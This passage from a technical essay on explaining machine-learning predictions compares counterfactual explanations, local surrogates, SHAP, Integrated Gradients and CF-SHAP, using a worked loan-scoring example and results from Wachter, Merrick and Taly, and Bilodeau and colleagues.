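The nearest approval need not be unique, and it may not exist. Stalnaker assumed a single closest world, while Lewis allowed for ties and for cases where there is always a closer one. Suppose the median absolute deviation among the lender's customers is 10 for income and 20 for debt. On the scaled distance, an income of 60 with a debt of 10 is then 1.5 away, and so are an income of 55 with no debt and every combination on the line between them. If the lender required a score above 0 rather than at least 0, there would be no nearest approval, since an income of 60.1 would be enough, but so would 60.01. The lack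 of a nearest approval hardly matters in practice, but ties mean that software may give her one of many equally good answers without mentioning the rest.

### Choosing a target for a score

The claim that every contrasting case lies across a boundary assumes that the model sorts inputs into classes. Many models instead return a number, which has no boundary until someone picks a value to contrast it with. In Wachter and colleagues' law-school example, the target was the average grade, but a student could equally have asked about the top tenth. Their second network estimated a woman's risk of diabetes on a scale from 0 to 1, and they asked what would have given her a risk of 0.5.

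In the loan model, the target score can determine which feature the explanation mentions. Suppose the applicant wants to know why her score was −2 rather than something higher, and the distance is again the sum of the changes in thousands. For a target of −1.9, the nearest change is to pay off 1 of debt, since reaching it through income would take a raise of 5.5. For −1, clearing the debt and raising her income by 10 are equally close. For any target above −1, the nearest change is to raise her income alone.

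A counterfactual therefore agrees with the gradient when its target is close to the model's current output, and starts to disagree as the target moves further away. For the lender's decision, the target is 0 because the lender uses that cut-off. When a model's output isn't used for such a decision, whoever writes the explanation has to choose the target, and that choice is as open as the choice of neighbourhood width in a local explanation.

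### One counterfactual or a pattern

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward judges an explanation by whether it can answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", which means showing how the outcome would have changed if somebody had intervened on the factors it cites. This supports part of the case for crossing the boundary. If the outcome is either approval or rejection, a change that leaves an applicant rejected does not change the outcome, so at least some of the answers have to concern approval.

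But Woodward wants a pattern of dependence, and a single counterfactual gives only one point. An applicant who learns that she would have got the loan with an income of 60 still doesn't know what would happen if she earned 57 and paid off some debt, or whether paying off all of it would help. She can answer every such question about the decision from the condition a ≥ 55 + d/2, which means she needs an income of at least 55 plus half of what she owes. If she also cares about her score, she needs to know that income up to 50 adds nothing to it, which the gradient indicates. By Woodward's standard, the gradient and the nearest counterfactual are therefore each only part of a good explanation.

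The boundary of a real model can seldom be described so briefly. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, and they accept that the closest one may not be the most helpful. From "income 60, debt 10" and "income 55, no debt", the applicant could guess that each extra thousand of debt raises the income she needs by 500. She would be right, but she could not tell from two points alone that the boundary is straight between them.

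Wachter and colleagues start from the theory of knowledge rather than from theories of causal explanation. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this to "if q were false, S would not believe p", and count q as an explanation of S's belief. If someone trusts a colleague because he is a Capricorn, his star sign explains the trust even though it has nothing to do with trustworthiness. In the same way, a counterfactual explanation describes what the lender's model depends on, so it can be correct even if income has no effect on whether people repay their loans.

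### Searching for the nearest counterfactual

To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues keep the trained model fixed and search over its inputs for the x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here f is the model's output, x is the instance, and y′ is the target output. The first term penalises an x′ whose output misses the target. The second is the distance between x and x′, for which they suggest their scaled Manhattan distance. λ sets the balance between the two terms. If the output misses the target at all, the total grows without limit as λ increases, so maximising over λ forces the output to match. In practice, they solve the problem for one λ, increase it, and repeat until the output is close enough.

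The loan model shows why λ has to grow. Suppose the deviations are 20 for income and 5 for debt, as in the earlier example, and the target score is 0. With λ = 1, the best x′ has an income of about 59.4 and the same debt of 10. Its score is −0.125, which is still a rejection, because raising income further would add more to the distance than it would take off the penalty. With λ = 10, the income is about 59.94.

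The search can also get stuck. Most search programs repeatedly take a small step that lowers the total. A program that starts from the applicant's own record will never raise her income, because between 45 and 50 more income adds distance without improving the score. With a large λ, it will pay off her debt instead. If debt is constrained to be non-negative, the search stops at no debt and a score of −1. Without that constraint, it ends up near a debt of −10, which the formula would approve. So the flat region that makes the gradient for income zero can also keep a counterfactual search from changing income. Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points and keep the best result. The other solutions can serve as the additional counterfactuals they recommend.

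They also ran into impossible values. The law-school data recorded race as 0 for white students and 1 for Black students, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. So they ran the search twice, once with race fixed at each permitted value, and kept the closer result. In the diabetes example, they restricted every variable to the range seen in the training data.

Using the Manhattan distance is meant to keep explanations short. Its penalty is proportional to the size of a change, so the search tends to put the whole change into the feature that improves the output most relative to the penalty. Squaring the change instead makes the penalty for small changes very small, so the search spreads the change over many features. This is why the applicant's nearest approval changes one feature under the Manhattan distance and two under the squared penalty.

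With the scaled Manhattan distance, Wachter and colleagues' explanations for five law students all left the grade-point average unchanged. Three changed only the entrance exam score. The other two, for the Black students, changed the exam score and the student's race to white. For the diabetes network, which used eight variables, they listed explanations for three women. Two changed only the insulin level, and the third changed insulin and blood glucose.

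### Extrapolating from a local line

An appendix to the same paper compares counterfactuals with local linear approximations. Wachter and colleagues liken the problem to answering a driver who asks which way is north. Pointing is enough for a short trip, but on a longer one a road that starts out northwards may double back, and for a very long one the best advice may be to ignore the compass and find the motorway.

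They then draw a wavy curve that gives a score for each value of a single input, and fit straight lines to it over ranges of different widths around one point. Some of the lines rise and others fall. Suppose somebody wants to know how to get a score of −10 or less. The line based on the slope at the point itself predicts a score of −10 at an input of −2.5, where the real score is 91.5. Two other lines are flat, which implies that the score cannot change. A fourth predicts −10 at an input of about 0.9, where the curve has a local peak. The counterfactual explanation, that the score would have been −10 or less if the input had been 2.15, is correct.

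We can apply the same test to the lines fitted to the loan model in the previous section. Extending a line until it reaches a score of 0 gives the income at which it would predict approval, and the correct income is 60.

| Incomes sampled | Income at which the line predicts approval | Model's score at that income |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 50 | none | – |
| 35 to 55 | 105 | 9.0 |
| 25 to 65 | 67.7 | 1.5 |
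| 5 to 85 | 50.8 | −1.8 |

An applicant who relied on the second row would wait for far more income than she needs, and one who relied on the last row would reapply after a small raise and be turned down.

The test favours counterfactuals because it requires what they are designed to provide. Wachter and colleagues concede that the two approaches are "generally incomparable" and that a counterfactual would not help somebody who wanted a local linear approximation. But they argue that only counterfactuals give some indication of whether a pay rise makes it worth reapplying. That indication is limited because, on a wavy curve, an input of 2.15 may give the desired score while a slightly larger one does not. In the loan model, every income above 60 is also good enough, but the applicant cannot learn this from the counterfactual alone.

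### Fitting a surrogate at the boundary

A local surrogate and a counterfactual can also be combined. The counterfactual locates the part of the boundary that matters for the instance, and a simple model fitted there describes the boundary's direction. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) propose such a method, Local Surrogate, in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*. They argue that a surrogate needs examples of both classes to approximate the boundary, and that sampling around the instance may not provide them.

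The method first finds the nearest boundary point with an earlier algorithm, Growing Spheres. Growing Spheres draws random inputs from a sphere around the instance and enlarges the sphere until the classifier labels some of them differently from the instance. The method then draws new inputs, spread evenly through a second sphere centred on the boundary point, runs the classifier on them, and fits the surrogate to the results.

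To test it, Laugel and colleagues trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on an artificial dataset of two interlocking half-moons and on four real datasets. They used the AUC to measure how well each surrogate reproduced the forest's predictions at random points in a small sphere around the instance. The AUC is 1 if the surrogate ranks every member of one class above every member of the other, and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. They compared their method with LIME at its default width and at a smaller width chosen for each dataset.

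| Dataset | LIME | LIME, reduced width | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

On the real datasets, reducing LIME's width made little difference, but moving the samples to the boundary made a large one. Laugel and colleagues argue that LIME with a smaller width still draws its samples from the whole dataset and only changes their weights, so broad trends still outweigh local ones. The test spheres were centred on the instance rather than on the boundary, which makes the comparison fairer. The half-moons result is less certain than the others because the table's caption gives the radius of the test sphere as 0.05 of the largest distance in the data, while the text gives 0.2 for this dataset. For the four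 real datasets, both give 0.05. A sphere that small may not reach the boundary for some instances, a problem that Laugel and colleagues leave for later work.

For the loan applicant, Local Surrogate would start from the nearest boundary point by straight-line distance, an income of 57 and a debt of 4. All incomes within a radius of 4 of that point are above 50, so the boundary there is a straight line and a linear surrogate can match it exactly. The surrogate would give income twice as much weight as debt, with the opposite sign. This gives the applicant useful information that the gradient couldn't. Strictly, though, it is a local explanation for someone with an income of 57 and a debt of 4. That person would gain 0.2 points from another thousand of income, whereas the applicant would gain nothing. The surrogate would still do perfectly on a test of decisions in a small sphere around the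 applicant, because it correctly predicts that the lender rejects everyone there, so a perfect result on such a test does not guarantee that a surrogate captures how the score behaves near the instance.

Adam White and Artur d'Avila Garcez take a different approach in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (2019). Their system, CLEAR, keeps a regression model around the instance but uses the boundary to check it. For individual features, CLEAR finds the smallest change that would by itself take the instance to the boundary. It then uses the regression to estimate where the boundary is, and counts the distance between the estimated and actual boundary points as the regression's error. The known boundary points also help improve the fit. Like Woodward, White and d'Avila Garcez want an explanation to cover both the prediction and how it would change if things had been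 different.

Judged this way, the lines fitted to the loan model rank differently. The line for incomes of 40 to 50, which fitted best at the applicant's own income, is useless because it never reaches a score of 0. The line for 35 to 55 misses the true boundary income of 60 by 45, the one for 25 to 65 by 7.7, and the one for 5 to 85 by 9.2. A range of intermediate width is best, and this reason for preferring it doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what counts as near. However, the check doesn't work for her debt, because paying off all of it would not take her to the boundary.

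## The case for comparing with distant reference data

Whether the applicant's debt of 10 helped or hurt her depends on what the lender's other customers owe. If most of them owe about 30, her low debt helped her. Neither the gradient nor the nearest approved case can show this, because the gradient for debt is the same however much she owes, and the nearest approved case may have the same debt as hers. The comparison has to include customers who may be very different from her.

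Likewise, an applicant's question "How much did my income matter?" is incomplete without something to compare her income with. A gradient compares it with an almost identical income, and a counterfactual search compares it with the income at the nearest approved point. Neither is an obvious choice if she wants to know what was unusual about her application. She would more naturally compare herself with a typical customer, or with all customers. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that when people blame a cause for an outcome, they implicitly use the absence of that cause as a baseline.

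### What people treat as normal

*Norm Theory*, by Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller (1986), describes how people find something to compare an event with. An event brings to mind alternatives, some remembered and some imagined, which together form a norm for each attribute of the event. The normality of a value is how readily it comes to mind divided by how readily the most available value does, so it ranges from 0 to 1. An event is surprising when alternatives to it come to mind easily. For example, if Marty was fond of his aunt and tends to show his feelings, we may be surprised that he does not cry at her funeral, even if he rarely cries and nobody else there is crying.

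The theory also holds that people associate more regret with a bad outcome that follows unusual behaviour than with one that follows routine behaviour. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) reports two preregistered studies, with 684 participants, that reproduced this effect. The studies support the theory's account of regret, but they do not show how people want a prediction explained.

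Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, cite norm theory and related work for the view that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with normal ones. They conclude that whoever asks for an explanation should choose the reference cases deliberately. However, norm theory gives little support to using the same reference for everybody. Its central claim is that people work out norms after an event, by thinking of alternatives to that particular event. These alternatives keep the features people regard as fixed and vary the others. An applicant who thinks of her age as fixed would compare herself with people of her age, who may have very different incomes and debts but are still only part of the lender's customer base. Merrick and Taly also want the references to be relevant. To explain why grading software gave a student's work a B+, they would compare it with submissions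 that got an A−, not with all of them.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Once somebody has chosen a reference case, the difference between its output and the instance's has to be divided among the features. A popular way to do this is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and shares out the payoff of a joint effort among the players. Here the players are the features. The calculation goes as follows:

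1. Start with the reference case and put the features in some order.
2. Following that order, change each feature to the instance's value and record how much the output moves.
3. Repeat this for every possible order, and average the movements for each feature.

As a formula, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = (1/M) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(M − 1, |S|).

M is the number of features, and S runs over every set of features that does not include i. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the instance's values and the others have the reference's values. Dividing by C(M − 1, |S|), the number of sets the same size as S, gives each set size the same total weight. The number of sets doubles with every extra feature, so software usually estimates the result from a sample of them.

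Suppose the reference is a customer with an income of 80 and a debt of 30. This customer scores 2, which is 4 more than the applicant. Changing the income to the applicant's 45 takes the score from 2 to −4, and then changing the debt to the applicant's 10 takes it from −4 to −2. In the other order, the debt takes the score from 2 to 4, and the income takes it from 4 to −2. Either way, income contributes −6 and debt contributes +2. The order makes no difference because the score is a sum of separate terms for income and debt.

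If the reference is instead a customer with an income of 60 and no debt, who scores 1, income gets −2 and debt gets −1, so the same debt now counts against the applicant. Both answers are correct, because she owes 20 less than the first customer and 10 more than the second. Whether her debt helped or hurt depends on whom she is compared with.

In both cases, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the instance and its output for the baseline: −6 + 2 = −4, and −2 − 1 = −3. This property, called completeness, guarantees that no part of the difference is missing or counted twice. It does not guarantee that the attributions show how the score would respond to a change. This limitation underlies Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorems.

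*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies Shapley values to predictions and usually takes a whole dataset as the reference. Merrick and Taly prove that when SHAP fills in missing features from the reference cases without regard to the known features, its attributions are the average of those computed against each reference case separately.

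This average differs from a comparison with a single average customer. Compared with all the lender's customers, whose incomes are spread evenly from 10 to 90, the applicant's income gets −2, as before, and her debt gets +1 if their debts average 20. Compared with one customer who has the average income of 50 and the average debt of 20, her income gets 0, because the model gives neither of them any points for income, and her debt still gets +1. She therefore scores one point less than the customers' average score but one point more than a customer with average features, because customers with high incomes raise the average score.

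Averaging can also hide a feature that matters. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of 210 bike rentals in a particular hour. The hour of day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals because its positive and negative values mostly cancelled out. In more than 60% of the comparisons with single reference cases, it had the largest attribution of any feature. The average was also hard to estimate. From 100 reference cases, they estimated it at −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. They recommend checking the spread of the attributions before relying on the mean. They also tried grouping the reference cases that gave similar attributions and reporting a mean for each group.

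### What the uniqueness proof leaves open

SHAP is appealing partly because Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three requirements. The attributions must account for the whole output. A feature with the same value in the instance and the reference must get zero. And if a feature contributes at least as much in one model as in another, whichever other features are present, its attribution must be at least as high in the first model. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof takes as given v, the model's output when only some of the features are present. Somebody still has to decide how to define that output, and the choice affects the attributions.

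Merrick and Taly show how much Shapley values can vary with the reference data, using an imaginary model for a removal firm that hires every man and no women. In the data, 50% of the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women who do not. The model's average output is 0.9, and its output for a man who lifts well is 1. SHAP's original definition fills in his missing features only from people who share his known ones. Since every good lifter in the data is a man, knowing that he lifts well is enough to raise the expected output to 1. His sex and his lifting therefore get 0.05 each, although the model ignores lifting. KernelSHAP fills in missing features from everyone in the data and gives his sex 0.1 and his lifting 0. IME treats all possible values as equally common, so half of its imaginary applicants are women, and it gives his sex 0.5. All three methods produce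 Shapley values, and the same proof applies to each.

### Integrated Gradients and flat regions

Sundararajan and colleagues use baselines because the gradient can be zero for a feature that affects the output. In their one-input example, 1 − max(0, 1 − x), the output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Between a baseline of 0 and an instance of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and only x has changed, but the gradient at 2 is zero. They therefore require "sensitivity": if the instance and the baseline differ in one feature and get different outputs, that feature must have a non-zero attribution. The loan applicant's income is also in a flat region. Sundararajan and colleagues add that fitting a simple model nearby, as LIME does, may not help, because the samples may never leave the flat region.

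Their own method, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the instance x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in the feature:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

Here α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the instance. As income falls from 80 to the applicant's 45, its gradient is 0.2 for the first 30 thousand and 0 for the last 5. The average gradient is 0.2 × 30/35, or about 0.171, and multiplying it by the change of −35 gives income an attribution of −6. The gradient for debt is −0.1 throughout and debt falls by 20, so debt gets +2. These attributions equal the Shapley values and satisfy completeness. Income gets a nonzero attribution even though the applicant is in the flat region, because most of the path lies outside it.

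Software replaces the integral with a sum of gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough and recommend using completeness as a check. With 10 points between the reference customer and the applicant, income would get −5.6 and debt +2. The total is −3.6 instead of −4, so more points are needed.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree when features interact. Suppose a model returns the smaller of its two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the instance is (1, 3). The first input is always the smaller one along the straight path, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit for the output's rise from 0 to 1. Shapley values instead credit whichever input changes second, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed, and averaging over the two orders gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede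 that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective. They speculate that Shapley values may also be at a disadvantage because computing them requires running the model on mixtures of the instance and the baseline, which may be very different from any real case.

There is also a uniqueness argument for Integrated Gradients. Any path that moves each feature steadily from the baseline to the instance gives complete attributions, but Sundararajan and colleagues argue that only the straight path always treats interchangeable features alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it offers new sets of axioms that do single out the method. But completeness and the other axioms hold for any baseline, so better axioms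 of this kind do not help anyone choose a baseline.

### Choosing the reference

Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline that scores near zero and carries no signal, such as a black image for a network that recognises objects. A near-zero score alone is not enough, because tiny changes to a picture of a microscope can give it a score of zero for "elephant" while leaving the microscope in place. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still describes the baseline as an uninformative input with a near-zero score.

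A loan application has no neutral reference equivalent to a black image. The lender would reject a person with no income and no debt, with a score of −1, so that person is not neutral. Comparing the applicant with that person gives income an attribution of 0, because the model treats incomes of 0 and 45 alike. Requiring a score of exactly zero does not identify a single reference, because every point on the decision boundary has that score. The table shows how the explanation of the same application changes across a few references.

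| Reference: income, debt | Reference's score | Attribution for income | Attribution for debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 30 | 2 | −6 | +2 |
| 60, 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| 80, 50 | 0 | −6 | +4 |
| 55, 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0, 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 50, 20 | −3 | 0 | +1 |

Taly, who co-wrote both papers, no longer looks for a neutral baseline in his work with Merrick. They accept any reference that suits the question, as long as the reader interprets the attributions relative to it. But some references don't suit any sensible question. For example, Merrick and Taly explained why a model gave a well-educated person a low chance of earning more than $50,000. When they drew reference values evenly from the whole possible range, capital gains got nearly all of the attribution, −0.79. Over 90% of the people in the data had no capital gains, including this person, but the method made the comparison with imaginary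 people who almost all had some.

Merrick and Taly also explained why a model for the lending company Lending Club rejected a high-income borrower, whose risk of default it put at 0.28. Compared with all applications, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each got an attribution of 0.00. Compared with accepted applications only, they got 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Merrick and Taly say that without the second comparison, we would wrongly think these features were unimportant for the rejection. The difference is fairly small, though, since the number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution in both comparisons, at 0.10 and 0.11. The zeros are also correct if the question is how the borrower differs from applicants in general.

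Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021), in *Do Not Explain Without Context*, give an example where a feature's effect changes sign depending on the reference data. They explained a model's estimate of the goalkeeper Yuriy Lodygin's value. His rating for goalkeeping reflexes was 82, which is very high for a footballer, so it raised the estimate when he was compared with all players. It raised the estimate by less when he was compared with other goalkeepers, and lowered it when he was compared with the most valuable goalkeepers, who have even better reflexes. Somebody who wants to know why he is worth more than most players needs the comparison with all players, while a coach deciding what he should practise needs the one with the most valuable goalkeepers.

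To show that the effect isn't caused by model complexity, they also made up a linear credit score, 5/3 × wages + 2/3 × savings. They print each pair of values with savings first, but the signs they report are correct only if wages come first. With wages first, customers who defaulted have average wages of 25 and savings of 40, and customers who repaid have 75 and 60. The customer whose score they explain has wages of 40 and savings of 35. Because most of the population defaulted, his wages are above the overall average and get the more positive of the two attributions. When the reference is only the customers who repaid, wages get 5/3 × (40 − 75), or about −58, and savings get about −17. Changing only the reference therefore moves wages from the more positive attribution to the more negative one.

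Woźnica and colleagues recommend the second comparison for a customer who wants to know how to get credit. It shows that wages are the main difference between him and the people who repaid, but not how much more he would have to earn, because the average person who repaid may be far above the lender's cut-off.

### A fixed reference or a search

A distant baseline and a counterfactual both compare the applicant with somebody else. Somebody chooses the baseline before looking at her application, and the method then divides the difference in score among her features. For a counterfactual, the model and the distance measure determine the comparison, and the explanation is the set of changes to her application.

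With a fixed reference, the lender can compare one customer's attribution for income with another's, because both are relative to the same standard, whereas each customer has a different nearest approval. The lender also doesn't have to choose a target score or worry that a search will get stuck.

But a fixed reference may not answer the applicant's question. The customer with average features, an income of 50 and a debt of 20, is also rejected, so a comparison with that customer cannot explain why the applicant was rejected rather than approved. The customer with an income of 80 and a debt of 30 does get a loan, but a comparison with that customer exaggerates what the applicant lacks. Her attribution of −6 for income comes from a gap of 35 thousand, when 15 thousand more would be enough. Merrick and Taly use all approved customers as the reference, which ensures that she is compared with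 people who got loans but still exaggerates what she lacks.

### Counterfactuals as the reference

The two approaches are compatible because a counterfactual can be the baseline. If the baseline is the nearest approval at an income of 60 and a debt of 10, the applicant's income gets −2 and her debt gets 0. If it is the nearest approval by straight-line distance, at 57 and 4, the attributions are −1.4 and −0.6. Both pairs add up to −2, which is how far she falls short of approval.

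Albini, Long and colleagues (2021) developed this into a method called CF-SHAP in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*. It uses a set of counterfactuals as the reference data, so the comparison changes with each applicant. They want to explain why the lender rejected an applicant when it accepted similar people, rather than how she differs from accepted people in general. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' Neighbourhood SHAP also compares her mainly with similar people, but it includes those who got the same decision.

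CF-SHAP adds an arrow to each feature, pointing from the applicant's value towards the average value among the counterfactuals. Without the arrow, you can't tell from an attribution whether to increase or decrease the feature. Albini and colleagues show two inputs for which the same feature has a similar attribution, but to get a better decision it must increase for one input and decrease for the other. For the loan applicant, averaging over the two approvals at (60, 10) and (55, 0) gives −1.5 for income with an upward arrow, and −0.5 for debt with a downward one.

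Albini and colleagues tested the method with simulated users, who treat an explanation as a direction to move in. Each user changes only the few features that count most against her, in the direction the explanation gives, until the decision changes. Some users divide their effort in proportion to the attributions, and others divide it at random. An explanation is better if it lets the user change the decision with less effort, measured by how far she moves in the ranking of people on each feature. In the main experiment, the counterfactuals were the 100 nearest training examples with the opposite prediction. The models were ensembles of decision trees trained on two loan datasets and one wine-quality dataset.

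CF-SHAP won more often than it lost on all three datasets against methods that used the whole training set, the cases with the opposite label, or the cases with the opposite prediction as references. Its lead tended to grow when users could change more features. This held for both ways of dividing effort among features and for two ways of adding it up. However, some of the advantage may come from the arrows showing which way to change each feature, because CF-SHAP's arrows were specific to each person, while the other methods used one set for everybody, based on correlations in the training data. The test also measures only how well an explanation helps a rejected person change the decision. Albini and colleagues say that a comparison with the training set may still be useful to the model's developers, and they do not claim to know how real people would act on an explanation.

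On the loan model, which explanation gives the easier route to a loan depends on how one measures effort. Assume that changing income by a thousand takes as much effort as changing debt by a thousand. An applicant who follows the CF-SHAP numbers changes income and debt in a ratio of 3 to 1 and gets the loan at an income of about 57.9 and a debt of about 5.7. If she follows SHAP against all customers instead, she leaves her debt alone because its attribution is positive, and raises her income to 60. The CF-SHAP route is shorter by straight-line distance (13.6 against 15) but longer by the sum of the changes (17.1 against 15).

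## What each kind of explanation reveals about the model

The applicant's income has an attribution of −2 when she is compared with all the lender's customers. The attribution is correct as a comparison, but she will probably conclude, wrongly, that earning a little more would improve her score. Income adds nothing until it passes 50. Mathematical studies by several groups have mostly found that an explanation lets people safely infer little about the model's output for other inputs, unless they already know something about the model.

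### The same attribution from opposite models

Two models with a single feature t illustrate the problem, with a baseline of 0 and an instance of 1. The first model returns t. The second returns 3t up to t = 0.5 and 2 − t after that, so its output rises to 1.5 and then falls. Both return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the instance. A complete method must attribute the whole difference to the only feature, so it gives t an attribution of 1 in both models. But at the instance the first model's output is rising and the second's is falling, so the attribution doesn't show whether a higher t would raise the output.

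The reverse also happens. A third model returns 3 − 5t for t up to 0.5 and t after that. It matches the first model above 0.5, but its attribution is 1 − 3 = −2.

Bilodeau and colleagues (posted in 2022, published in revised form in 2024) prove that this affects every method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear if, whenever the score is a sum of one term per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own term. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

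They treat the inference as a hypothesis test. Suppose somebody wants to know whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases near the instance. She sees the attribution and picks an answer, possibly with some randomness. Her specificity is the lowest probability that she answers "rising" across all possible rising models, and her sensitivity is the lowest probability that she answers "falling" across all possible falling models. If she ignores the attribution and tosses a fair coin, both are 0.5. If she always answers "rising", they are 1 and 0. Any guess made without the attribution gives a sum of 1, and the theorem is that no way of using a complete and linear attribution gives a higher sum.

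The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to take a continuous range of values around the instance, and some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood. Second, the possible models must include those that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and follow straight lines outside it. Large enough neural networks built from units of the form max(0, z), the form of the income term in the loan model, satisfy the second assumption.

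The proof extends the example with t. For any behaviour near the instance and any attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both. The model follows the chosen behaviour inside the neighbourhood, and they adjust the slope of a straight piece outside it until the average output over the baseline produces the chosen attribution. They construct a rising model and a falling model this way, both with the same attribution. Someone who sees that attribution and answers "rising" with probability h is right with probability at most h on rising models and at most 1 − h on falling ones.

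In the loan example, comparing the applicant with a customer whose income is 80 gives her income an attribution of −6. Another lender could use an income term that rises in a straight line from 0 at 45 to 6 at 80. Her income would still get an attribution of −6, but each extra thousand would immediately add about 0.17 points. A third lender's term could fall slightly after 45 before rising to 6 at 80, and the attribution would again be −6.

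This is a serious problem for anyone who uses distant reference data to answer a question about nearby inputs, though −6 is still correct as a comparison. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says an advantage of axioms such as completeness is that they hold for any model or dataset. But completeness fixes only the total difference in a model's output between two points, and models that behave very differently between those points can have the same total.

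The theorem doesn't directly cover CF-SHAP, which uses counterfactuals as its reference data. Bilodeau and colleagues fix the baseline before they choose the two models, whereas CF-SHAP's baseline changes with the model. The theorem also doesn't cover SHAP's original definition, which fills in missing features only from people who share the known feature values. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for that definition but have not proved one.

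People do draw the kind of inference that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials, in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the trial's overall result. The theorem requires features with more than a few possible values, so it does not strictly apply to that study if each criterion is either on or off. Still, a value near zero can hide effects that cancel out, as it did for the hour of day in the bike-rental model.

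### How far the gradient can be trusted

Bilodeau and colleagues also show a task where the gradient succeeds and complete, linear methods fail. The task is to tell whether a very small change in a feature noticeably changes the output. They state that for small enough changes, a gradient-based test has a specificity and sensitivity of 1.

This is weaker than it seems, because how small the change must be depends on the model. The proposition states that one radius works for all the models under consideration, but the proof shows only that each model has a radius that works. No single radius works for all differentiable models, because for any radius there is a model that is flat at the instance and starts climbing halfway to that distance. The applicant's gradient for income is 0 and stays 0 for the next 5 thousand, but for somebody with an income of 49.9 thousand, the same gradient stays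 0 only for the next 0.1 thousand.

### Tests on trained networks

The theorem is about the worst case, so the models that cause the problem may be rare. Bilodeau and colleagues first address this with a simple family of models, axⁿ − x, where n is fixed and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. With the instance at 1 and a suitable baseline, the sign of the SHAP attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope for at least a quarter of these models. For example, x² − x is rising at 1, where its output is 0. If the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the average baseline output is 0.64, so the attribution is 0 − 0.64 = −0.64.

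They then tested trained networks on eight standard datasets. Five were tables covering wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, proteins in *E. coli* and abalone age. The other three were the image sets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points. For abalone, the networks predicted a number, with a mean squared error of 4.5. Average test accuracy was 80% for credit approval and CIFAR-10 and between 85% and 100% for the rest.

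For 20 test cases from each dataset, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the model's real outputs at 20 points. Then they checked whether the attributions could be used to determine if raising the feature gives a higher output than lowering it, and if the output is unusually sensitive to the feature. For images, they treated each pixel as a feature and tested a sample of ten pixels.

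SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. On the tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that adds small random noise sometimes did much better than guessing, but in many cases did not. On the images, every method performed about as well as guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues report these results as curves of true against false positives, without a summary figure for each method. They found similar results when they moved the features by 1% to 50% of their range.

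Part of the failure on the first question may come from how they read the attributions. They treat a high attribution as a sign that raising the feature raises the output. This can go wrong even for a linear model, where SHAP multiplies the feature's weight by the difference between the instance's value and the average. The applicant's debt gets +1 because she owes 10 less than the average customer. Under their rule, with a cut-off of zero, this would count as a sign that more debt raises her score. If she knows the average, she can divide +1 by −10 to get the correct slope of −0.1.

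This would also help explain why Integrated Gradients generally did worse with the average as its baseline than with each feature's minimum. No value is below the minimum, so with that baseline the sign of a linear model's attribution always matches the sign of the weight. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that published applications use attributions in the same way as their rule, so the experiments are a fair test of common practice. The experiments are less convincing as a measure of how much information the attributions contain. The theorem doesn't have this weakness because it covers every possible rule.

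### Asking the model directly

The remedy they propose is to run the model on the inputs in question. To find out whether the output responds to a feature, they draw random inputs near the instance and report a response if any of them changes the output. This never gives a false alarm. Suppose that the output changes by at most L per unit of input, and that somewhere within a range δ it changes by at least ε. According to their theorem, n random inputs detect the change with probability

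1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

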